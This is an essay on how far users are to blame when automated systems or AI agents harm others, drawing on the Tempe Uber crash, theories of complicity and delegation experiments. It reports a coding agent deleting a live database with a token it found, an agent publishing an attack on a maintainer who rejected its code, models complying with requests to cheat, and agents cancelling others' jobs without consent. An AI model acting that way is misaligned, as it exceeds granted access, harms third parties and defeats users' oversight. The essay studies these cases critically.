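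Blame also depends on what exactly people are unable to do. Nobody can stay perfectly alert for years, but a driver can choose to leave their phone in a bag, so it would be fair to blame them for picking it up.

Lapses of attention deserve some leniency because attention drifts without any decision. Their being normal is a weaker reason, since most drivers speed occasionally and this doesn't make speeding acceptable when they can decide not to. So a supervising driver whose eyes wandered to a shop window after forty dull minutes has a partial excuse, while one who looked down to read a message has very little excuse.

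### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

A lorry driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot brake, but people still blame the driver, who chose to set off exhausted. Philosophers call this *tracing*. A person who could not have avoided a failure at the time may still be to blame for it if it resulted from an earlier choice that they controlled and that was unreasonable because they could have expected it to lead to such a failure.

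For the supervising driver, the earlier choice might be switching the system on. But if hardly anyone can watch such a car properly, treating that choice as a fault would make nearly everyone who uses one blameworthy, including people who never hit anything. Whether that is fair depends on how safe the car is with an ordinary, imperfect person supervising it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person driving by hand injures someone once every 1.5 million kilometres, and the same person supervising the system with the usual lapses does so once every 3 million. Switching the system on would then halve the danger to cyclists and would not be a fault. If the numbers were reversed, it would be a fault for anyone who knew them. An ordinary owner cannot measure these rates and has to rely largely on what the manufacturer and regulators publish.

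The fault is easier to trace to a more specific choice. Someone who switches the system on so they can answer emails knows they will not be watching the road. They do wrong by switching it on, even if they could not have reacted in time later. Someone who realises they have barely looked at the road for ten minutes, and carries on anyway, is much like the exhausted lorry driver.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin briefly consider a reply of this kind. They accept that drivers may be aware of their own alertness and responsible for it, and suggest the law could require drivers to pull over when their alertness fades. They doubt this would work, but leave the question to future data. One reason for doubt is that people often do not notice their attention drifting. A distracted driver, unlike a tired one, may feel fine, and on most days nothing happens to correct that impression.

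An owner who has had the car for six months has probably looked up many times to find that the traffic has moved, and so knows better than a new owner that their attention drifts. But six months of safe driving have also made it harder to keep watching. It therefore seems fairer to blame the experienced owner for failing to take precautions, such as putting the phone out of reach or driving by hand for a while, than for the lapse itself.

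### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. Uber had given her three weeks of training, and she had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. Even after that delay, the system would not brake hard if this would only soften the impact.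 Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds while driving the same section of road earlier in the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

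An article in the Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. Two to four seconds is not long, but drivers often have to react faster. Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death.

The NTSB describes her distraction both as a typical effect of automation complacency and as deliberate. These descriptions are compatible, because watching a show may well have felt safe after 73 runs and still have been her choice. She was already streaming when the trip began, so her attention did not simply drift during a long, boring drive. Starting the show was fully under her control and obviously incompatible with her job, and Uber's policy prohibited using a phone. Her failure to watch the road can therefore be traced to an earlier blameworthy choice about as clearly as in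 any case.

Uber was at fault too. Its cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the footage, which could have revealed the phone use. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. The NTSB lists Uber's poor oversight and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, along with weak supervision by the state and Herzberg crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Blaming only Vasquez would make her what critics call a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system. But Uber's faults don't excuse hers, since she would have known not to watch television even if nobody was checking.

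Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The lesser charge arguably describes her conduct better. It concerns the danger she created, which would have been much the same if Herzberg had not been on the road that night. It also doesn't require a court to decide how much of the death was due to her and how much to Uber.

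Vasquez's case is a poor guide to judging the ordinary supervising driver, who isn't paid to watch and probably has no training. A driver who glances away for six seconds after forty minutes of attention does something much less serious than one who watches a show throughout a trip. Still, both had time to brake, and people outside the car were relying on both to look.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

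On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which contained the live data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

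The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. He was answerable to them, in the sense used earlier, and acted accordingly. Railway later restored the data (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

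Crane is a real user of an AI agent, and the rental firms are the third parties. He could not reasonably have stopped the deletion as it happened, so any fault of his came earlier. To stop it, he would have had to read every command and be ready to interrupt within seconds, which is the kind of duty that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject.

Crane may have been at fault for leaving such a powerful token where the agent could find it. He says that he created it to manage web domains, had no idea it could delete data, and that Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens did exist. But he admits that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required. Given that admission, Crane's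 ignorance seems largely excusable.

Crane's backup arrangements are harder to excuse. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, although Crane says this was buried. The most recent backup he could recover himself was three months old. A company that looks after other firms' bookings should keep a recent copy elsewhere. Crane could have seen the need for one without foreseeing anything about agents, because disks fail and employees delete things too.

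Crane's safety rules count partly for him and partly against him. He gave the agent explicit rules, which is more than the car seller did, and the agent broke them. But a person who writes a rule against destructive commands has foreseen that the agent might run one. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing." Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its rules but never exceeded its access. Restricting access is therefore the more reliable precaution, and a user who knows this but relies on instructions alone is taking a risk with other people's data. This criticism applies only weakly to Crane, who thought the token was already restricted, but it would apply more strongly to someone who read his account and changed nothing.

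### Warnings, training and approval prompts

A company might try to make users more responsible by warning them, training them or asking them to approve what the system does. Skitka tested versions of all three in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs on the same flying task. The experimenters told some students they could check the aid's instructions, told others they must, and taught the rest about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

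None of these measures reduced omission errors. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error made fewer commission errors, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The order to check, the "Verify" prompt and the presence of a second person had no significant effect on either kind of error.

The result for pairs raises some doubt about whether a second operator would have saved Elaine Herzberg, as one might infer from the NTSB's criticism of Uber. But Skitka's co-pilots had multiplication problems to work on, and even an inattentive colleague in the next seat would probably have discouraged Vasquez from watching television.

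These findings limit how much a warning can change the user's moral position. Drivers who read "stay alert" learn of their duty but do not get better at fulfilling it. A warning can still matter for the earlier choice to use the system. A driver who knows that attention fades and could easily drive by hand has less excuse for using the system on a crowded street when tired. Where people have no real alternative, a warning that does not change their behaviour mainly protects the company that wrote it.

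Training somewhat strengthens the tracing argument for commission errors, because a trained person who follows a bad instruction was better equipped to avoid the error. No similar argument applies to the supervising driver, whose error was an omission.

A user who approves an agent's action without checking it has authorised the action, rather than merely failed to stop it. Suppose the car seller's agent had displayed its message about the crash history and asked for permission to send it. If the seller tapped "approve" without reading, they would have authorised the lie. This would be hard to excuse if it was the only prompt of the evening, since the message was one sentence long and the seller had the service records. If it came after fifty-nine prompts about greetings and photographs, the tap would be much weaker evidence of how the seller treats buyers.

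Skitka's "Verify" label appeared with every instruction, so its failure does not show that a rare prompt would fail too. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. An unusual request that takes some effort seems more likely to make people stop and think, though this needs testing.

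Giving people more time to intervene may work better than reminding them to pay attention. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has delayed deletions requested through its programming interface by 48 hours, and users can undo them in that time. Users do not have to watch continuously to benefit, and one who ignores a clear notice for two days has had a real chance to intervene. A car cannot postpone a collision, but it can detect that its driver has looked away. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that send an alert when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds. If the supervising driver's car had sent such an alert, and the driver had heard it but kept looking away, they could no longer say that their attention had merely drifted.

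## When delegating makes the user complicit

The agent's user not only left a log unread but also started the sale, wrote the instruction and took the money, so the buyer might well call them complicit in the lie. *Complicity* is responsibility for contributing to or taking part in a wrong that someone else carries out. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what it is for, is complicit in the burglary.

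### Two accounts of complicity

The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people are complicit in what others do, and accountable for it, when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made any difference. Pauer-Studer (2018) sets out and criticises this view in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. For Kutz, taking part requires a *participatory intention*, a person's intention to do their share of something a group does. If one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese, each intends their shopping to contribute to the picnic.

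Kutz's account is meant for wrongs in which no individual's contribution makes much difference. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses someone who belonged to a group that killed 35,000 civilians for no military purpose. There would be something morally wrong with a member who was indifferent because the same number would have died without them.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, think Kutz's test for complicity is too strict. A householder who gives money to the Scouts contributes to their project without joining the troop, and people can likewise contribute to a wrong from the outside. At a minimum, the contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. The person must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, both that they are contributing and that the act they contribute to is wrong. Someone who meets these conditions can fairly be asked to justify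 their contribution, although they may have a good defence.

Blame for complicity comes in degrees, and *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises their way of grading it as a formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility, meaning how voluntarily they acted and how much they knew. B is the badness of the wrong, C is the size of the person's contribution, and S is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and so bears no blame, however bad the robbery. A dealer who knowingly sells a gun to a murderer, and cares only about the money, has an S of zero but still bears blame under the first half of the formula.

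Nobody could really calculate with this formula, since its quantities have no units. It is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a user. Its second half leaves out contribution, so by that half alone, a person who merely wished the murderer well would be to blame, but the minimum conditions rule that person out.

### Accomplice or perpetrator

On both accounts, complicity requires that someone else commit the wrong. If a software agent is not a moral agent, it commits no wrong when it misleads a buyer, so the seller using it has nobody to be complicit with.

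This does not excuse the seller. Criminal law has long covered people who use an *innocent agent*, such as a courier who delivers a bomb believing it to be a book. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains, the law treats whoever sent the courier as the perpetrator rather than an accessory. The paper is mostly about humans whom an AI hires to do innocent-looking parts of a crime, but it adds that an AI agent following a user's criminal instructions might also count as an innocent agent, if the law ever came to prosecute AI agents.

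In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) reaches a similar result in morality with two examples. In one, a man who wants his innocent enemy dead asks a friend to do the killing and thinks there is a 60% chance that the friend will. In the other, he builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. The enemy dies in both. Bazargan-Forward argues that the man is responsible on the same basis whether he used a person or a device, because in both cases he culpably did something that caused a death.

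Lying seems to be an exception. If one person pays another to lie, only the second person lies. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish called such acts "nonproxyable" because nobody can commit them through someone else. Bazargan-Forward accepts this as a point about language but thinks intentionally bringing about a lie is morally about as bad as telling one. He allows that the person who pays may act somewhat less wrongly, because the other might refuse. That excuse is weaker for someone whose agent nearly always obeys.

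A user who cannot be an accomplice may still be guilty of a wrong of their own. The wrong is deception if they meant the buyer to believe something false, recklessness if they knew of the risk and took it anyway, and negligence if they should have known. The two accounts of complicity are still a good guide to the facts that decide which wrong it is, namely what the user intended, knew and could have changed.

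Users can also be complicit with the humans who make or run an AI. Suppose a taxi company programs its cars to protect paying passengers by unfairly endangering pedestrians. A rider who knows this and books anyway helps to pay for it. That is enough to make the rider complicit on Lepora and Goodin's account, although one fare among millions is a tiny contribution. Kutz would probably consider the rider a customer rather than a participant. The rider in the running case has no reason to suspect the company of wrongdoing, and is not complicit on either account. The supervising driver who looked away is at fault for their own lapse, not for complicity.

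### Ordering a lie and inviting one

Small changes to the car sale change the seller's moral position. A seller who tells the AI to "say it has never been in a crash" is the perpetrator of a deception, and delivering it through software is no more of a defence than sending it by post.

The seller in the original case told the agent only to get the best price. Kutz's account gives little reason to count this as taking part in a deception. He discusses Miriam, a pacifist whose university lab research, funded by the Defense Department, is on technology likely to end up in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's larger project, so she must have that project in view. The seller's instruction, by contrast, makes sense without a lie, since people sell cars honestly every day.

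Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people can easily deceive themselves about their own work. She would ask whether a person's description of what they do is defensible, given the rules and aims of the practice they belong to. Her subject is organisations, and her main example is a judge in the SS, but the same test applies to people who delegate to AI agents. A seller can defend saying "I only asked for the best price" if agents usually bargain honestly, but not if the seller knows that this agent gets its prices by misleading people.

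Bazargan-Forward offers a different reason to hold the seller responsible. A disabled man asks a friend to clean his front yard. The friend later drives past a messy yard and cleans it without realising whose it is, recklessly damaging a neighbour's orchids. The man's request did not cause any of this, but Bazargan-Forward thinks he owes the neighbour something for the orchids because he had made the friend his agent for that job. On this account, people answer for what their agents foreseeably do while pursuing the goals they were given. A false statement about a crash serves the seller's goal of a high price. But someone becomes an agent in this sense only by agreeing to act, and software does not agree to anything, so the argument applies to the seller only by analogy. It also supports the claim that the seller should repair the loss better than the claim that the seller is a bad person.

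Lepora and Goodin's conditions for complicity are the strictest on the seller here, since a seller can meet them through culpable ignorance. How culpable the ignorance is depends partly on why the seller said so little in the instruction. Some sellers may not think about honesty, while others may hope the AI will tell a lie they would be ashamed to request.

### Cheating by delegation

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they do not have to spell it out. The researchers used the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty, in which participants see a die roll and report the number, earning one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

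In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or handed the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll in person | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
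| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program chose to use it, regardless of the method. Their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that using a dial or a set of examples lets them avoid this discomfort. This is probably part of the explanation, but it does not account for the result for rules. Participants who wrote rules had to spell out the cheating for each number, and about a quarter still did so, compared with one in twenty who cheated in person. The researchers had not predicted this drop in honesty. Delegating the reporting seems to make cheating easier even when people have to state the cheating explicitly.

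The 15% figure also needs care because the researchers counted participants as dishonest if they set the dial even one notch away from accuracy, and a person who chose the middle may not have thought of this as asking for false reports. Changing the labels on the dial did not alter the result. But the design cannot distinguish people who wanted cheating without having to say so from people who barely thought about it, and the researchers found no clear pattern in participants' answers about their moral emotions. The difference matters for the car seller, who is much more to blame for leaving honesty out on purpose than for forgetting it.

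Like the car seller, the 390 participants in a third study typed their instructions, and each wrote some for a human agent and some for a machine agent. By the participants' own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. Ordinary users who type their requests may therefore be much more honest than the results for the dial suggest.

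Humans and machines differed more in how often they obeyed. The researchers gave the instructions to several language models and to 975 people, whom they paid to comply. When an instruction asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, while many of the humans refused and reported honestly. A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return, and hiding income on it took money from the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, humans complied with roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and the models with roughly 60% to 95%. In the tax study, people did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines, intending a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human 85.0%.

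A human broker who receives a dishonest order can thus protect the victim by refusing it, and a client who replaces the broker with software loses that check. This strengthens the case against a user who orders a lie, but it is weaker evidence about a user who sets a vague goal, because the compliance figures come from instructions that plainly asked for cheating.

Köbis and colleagues also tried six ways of adding a warning. The most effective was to end the user's instructions with a flat prohibition on misreporting. A general reminder about honesty and fairness was much less effective with most models. The sentence the car seller left out, which would have forbidden false statements, resembles the most effective warning.

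The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The sums were tiny, and nobody in the die-roll task had to mislead someone who relied on them. The models also only had to submit numbers, while an agent bargaining with a buyer has many chances to distort the truth.

People hid behind human intermediaries long before they had AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants chose an agent to decide how much money to give away. They tended to pick the agents who gave the least. Drugov, Hamman and Serra found that people became much more willing to bribe an official when they could go through an intermediary. Köbis and colleagues saw a similar tendency when participants chose human or machine agents by their past reports.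 Participants preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A seller who chooses an agent for its record of high prices, without asking how it gets them, may be doing much the same.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. The paper that describes Hamman's experiment found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. The effect of delegation probably depends on whether people stand to gain by being selfish through an agent.

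### Suspecting and not looking

Suppose a third seller gives the same bare instruction, then sees a phone notification with a message from the buyer saying she is relieved the car has a clean history. The seller can guess what the agent told her, but swipes the notification away and waits for the money.

Kutz describes a very similar case, in which an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike what the company does, but he keeps working with it, and Kutz counts him as complicit. The seller likewise has reason to believe that something is wrong and lets the sale go ahead. Lepora and Goodin's conditions cover this seller even more easily, because the ignorance is clearly the seller's own fault.

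Whether such *wilful ignorance* is as bad as knowledge seems to depend on what the seller would have done after reading the log, though courts often treat the two as equivalent. A seller who would have gone ahead anyway gains only an excuse from not looking, and deserves about as much blame as one who read every word. Although the buyer loses $1,500 either way, a seller who would have stopped the sale, but dreaded finding out, is weaker and less callous than the first.

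Checking would also take this seller little effort, since they need to open only the one conversation that worries them. Automation bias becomes a weaker excuse as the clue gets better.

When silence makes a person complicit, it is usually because it encourages the wrongdoer, as when criminals offend again because they know that a witness won't report them. Lepora and Goodin call this kind of tacit assent *connivance*. A software agent does not need encouragement and probably has no information about whether the seller is watching. But the seller is more than a witness. The sale is theirs to call off, and the buyer loses money because the seller lets it continue.

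A highly personalised agent might keep its user from ever suspecting that it is harming others. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, gives the hypothetical example of an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her own trades and begins to profit at the expense of less informed traders. She can see the trades, but they feel like her own competent strategy, so she never questions them. The draft makes predictions but reports no experiments. If the draft is right, such a user may be careless but is not wilfully ignorant, because she never had a suspicion to ignore.

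### Learning later and keeping the money

A fourth seller suspects nothing until she reads the log a week after the sale and finds the lie. By then she has been paid $9,000 and the buyer has the car.

This seller is not complicit in the lie. In *On complicity and compromise*, a summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) stress that complicity requires some actual or potential causal contribution. A person who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past may contribute nothing to it. Kutz's account leads to the same conclusion, because the seller cannot have intended to take part in something they learned of only afterwards. If the original instruction was careless, the seller remains at fault for that, but discovering the lie does not make them guilty of deceit.

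However, the wrong continues as long as the buyer believes that the car has never been in a crash. She may skip an inspection that she would otherwise have paid for, or repeat the claim when she sells the car. The seller knows that she is mistaken and that their own agent misled her, and can correct the mistake with one message. If the seller stays silent after learning this, they wrong her themselves, whether or not they were complicit in the agent's false claim.

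The seller has no good claim to the last $1,500, which the buyer agreed to pay only because of a false statement made on the seller's behalf. Someone who finds that the bank has credited them with a stranger's wages is in a similar position. They would be wrong to keep the money, even though they did nothing wrong in receiving it. Returning the $1,500 is not a punishment and does not depend on whether the seller was careless. The buyer might fairly ask to cancel the sale instead. The rider, by contrast, cannot hand back an escape from injury, so anything the rider owed the pedestrian would have to take a different form.

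If a seller learns of the lie and then gives the same agent the same instruction for their next car, they can no longer plead ignorance. They are knowingly risking another deception to get a better price.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. As he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainers were struggling with poor contributions from coding agents and had started to require a human who could show that they understood the code. The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing an article of about 1,100 words that attacked his character and tried to shame him into accepting the change.

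The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the whole thing a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own reminders and blog frequently. They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh and said they had not read the post before it went up. They also released the agent's personality document, which Shambaugh reproduced on The Shamblog. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to support free speech. It also said not to be an asshole or leak private information, and that "everything else is fair game".

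Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator instructed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He cites the speed of the research, the obvious invented facts and the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity as evidence of autonomy. The operator's anonymity, their unverifiable account and their six-day wait before coming forward count against it. Shambaugh says the exact scenario matters little to everyone else, because such attacks are now easy to produce in any case. It matters a great deal to the operator's moral position, because an operator who directed the attack was its perpetrator, like the seller who orders the lie.

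Suppose the operator's account is true and they never asked for an attack. An ordinary reader of the personality document might not have predicted a researched attack on a named person, but some kind of public quarrel was foreseeable. The operator sent an agent that was supposed not to back down into a place where volunteers turn down contributions every day, and gave it a blog. The agent could also edit the document, and the operator said they did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. This makes them less responsible for writing that line, but it also means they had left the agent free to rewrite its own rules and had not checked what it wrote.

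The short messages from Rathbun's operator are more damaging. When the agent told the operator about comments on its work, the reply was usually something like "you respond, dont ask me". Crane had no chance to step in when his coding agent deleted his company's database in nine seconds, whereas Rathbun's operator had many chances and told the agent to stop asking. A user who turns away an agent's questions has less excuse than one who never receives any, though the operator's conduct is not quite wilful ignorance, since they may have had no particular suspicion.

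After the attack, the agent reported that it was getting negative feedback, and the operator told it to "act more professional". They then left it running for six days and, in Shambaugh's account, did not explain why. The agent apologised, but the original article stayed up. By then the operator knew about the harm, could easily have ended it by removing the article, and had an interest in seeing how the experiment would turn out. They are much more clearly at fault for leaving the article online than for the article itself.

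The operator gave some explanation, which is part of being answerable, but an anonymous person cannot easily face further questions or put anything right. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi uses the case to argue that every agent acting in public needs a named human who authorised it and stays answerable for it. He calls the excuse that the bot did it "responsibility laundering". A rule like his would have helped Shambaugh. There is also a case for the operator's anonymity, since Shambaugh himself found clues to who they were and chose not to publish them because he feared a witch hunt.

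### Harms that many users cause together

The agents in these cases each harmed a particular person, but agents can also do harm jointly when many people send them to compete for the same thing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each person had a separate agent with groups in which a single coordinating agent served everyone. The study ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, using up to five models.

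In one setting, assistants placed a shared food order or booking for 4, 8 or 16 people. One person had made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, or eating early because of medication. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents that could message each other. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had taken it in before committing only 47% to 67% of the time. In most team runs, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request.

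In another setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored better overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so some people lost their work while the group gained. An AI model judged whether there was consent, and its judgments were not checked against human ones.

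*Worse Together* measures failures of coordination. Nearly every user in it made a reasonable request, so it is hard to call them complicit in the poor result. Kutz designed his account for harms to which no individual makes a difference, but it applies only to people who are trying to do something together, and these users had no common goal. Lepora and Goodin's account requires a wrongdoer to contribute to, and there may not be one here. The case is different when an agent cancels someone else's job, because there is a victim and the agent was working for a particular user. That user is in much the same position as the car seller, and should at least help to restore the job once they hear about it.

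Fault also depends partly on who can apply a remedy. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the assistants from placing an order until they had read every waiting message, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% when rerun without this check. Whoever runs the ordering platform can add such a check, but a person ordering a side dish cannot. Users would share the fault if they turned down an available coordinator because their own agent was better at getting ahead at others' expense.

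The harm from bare instructions to sales agents could add up in a similar way. If a thousand sellers tell their agents only to get the best price, and one agent in fifty lies about something important, twenty buyers overpay. Other buyers may then trust all sellers less, which costs the honest ones money. No single seller noticeably adds to that distrust, and the sellers are not acting as a group. Blaming each of them for it therefore seems wrong, though each is still to blame for the risk to their own buyer.

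### Whether a complicit user can blame others

A seller who discovers the lie may well be angry with the company that made the agent. The company could reply that the seller told the agent only to get the best price and has kept the profit. This reply challenges the seller's standing to blame, or their authority to make the complaint, but it does not show that the company did nothing wrong.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished two ways of silencing a critic like this. One is to point out that the critic has done the same sort of thing, which is a charge of hypocrisy. The other is to point out that they helped cause what they are complaining about. A complicit critic is open to the second charge even if they have never done anything similar. The idea is that blaming someone means calling on them to answer for a wrong, and a person who shares responsibility for that wrong should answer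 for their own part first.

The philosopher Macalester Bell rejects the idea that critics' own faults take away their standing to blame. Blame from a compromised person can still be accurate, show the company that it has done wrong, and warn other people. The car seller may also be the only person outside the company who can read the whole conversation, and it would be bad for future buyers if guilt kept the seller quiet.

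Bell's reply seems right about whether the seller should speak up, but it does not entitle the seller to be heard as an innocent party. The operator of MJ Rathbun, after listing how little they had done, wrote, "I'm sure the mob expects more". Some of the anger at the operator may have been excessive, and they could fairly have objected to that, but the objection was hard to take seriously from someone who had left an attack on a stranger online for six days. A car seller who admits giving a careless instruction and returns the $1,500 is in a far better position to complain about the agent. The buyer did nothing to bring about the lie, so she can blame both the seller and the company without settling anything first.

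## What people prefer as passengers and as pedestrians

The taxi in the running case broke a pedestrian's leg to save its rider from an injury that would probably have been worse. The rider did not ask for this, but many riders would have wanted it. Since 2015, psychologists have asked thousands of people whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone, and some have also asked participants whether they would buy a car that follows their answer. If riders want cars that put them first, they might seem to share responsibility for what those cars do.

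### Approving of one car and buying another

Much of this research follows *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys of people in the United States. In a survey of 182 people, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Another 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else, and even those who imagined a family member gave the sacrifice an average moral rating above the midpoint of the scale. But when participants rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise deaths, and 50 for one that would protect its passengers.

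A further 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*. Participants seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each is tempted to ride in a protective car and leave the sacrifices to others.

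Governments often deal with such dilemmas by making everyone follow the same rule. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents, because it would delay the adoption of safer cars.

The gap between approving and buying may come from hypocrisy, or from people being willing to accept a risk only if everyone else does, as with taxes. The answers about regulation count somewhat against the second explanation, since the law would have applied to every self-driving car. They don't refute it, because a person who disliked the law could keep driving by hand and make their own decisions in a crash. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that their figures describe early opinion on a new public issue and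 may not last.

### The same crash from different places

Three later groups of researchers asked people to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) showed German participants sketches of a car that had to hit either an obstacle, killing its passenger, or a group of one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Participants had 15 seconds to choose. People in the passenger role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, but in a replication with 365 adults, most people in that role still chose to do so when it would save two or more pedestrians. When there were several passengers and one pedestrian, people in the pedestrian role were the least willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still accepted the pedestrian's death to save several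 passengers.

People might have given these answers to look good. To check, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 people to imagine being a lone pedestrian in front of a car with five passengers. When asked directly, 41.0% said that the car should kill the five to save them. Other participants saw this statement next to a second one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two statements, or with both or neither. Nobody can work out an individual's view from that answer, but the researchers could work out the group's, because about 15.8% of Germans are born in those months. If a share π of the group would save themselves, the share answering "both or neither" should be

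0.158π + 0.842(1 − π)

which is about 57% when π is 40%. The actual estimate for π was 40.1%, almost the same as under direct questioning. The method can detect flattering answers, since in an earlier study it reduced the share of people who claimed to wash their hands properly from 94.5% to 78.1%. Everyone in this experiment played the pedestrian, however, so it is only indirect evidence that people in the passenger role were sincere.

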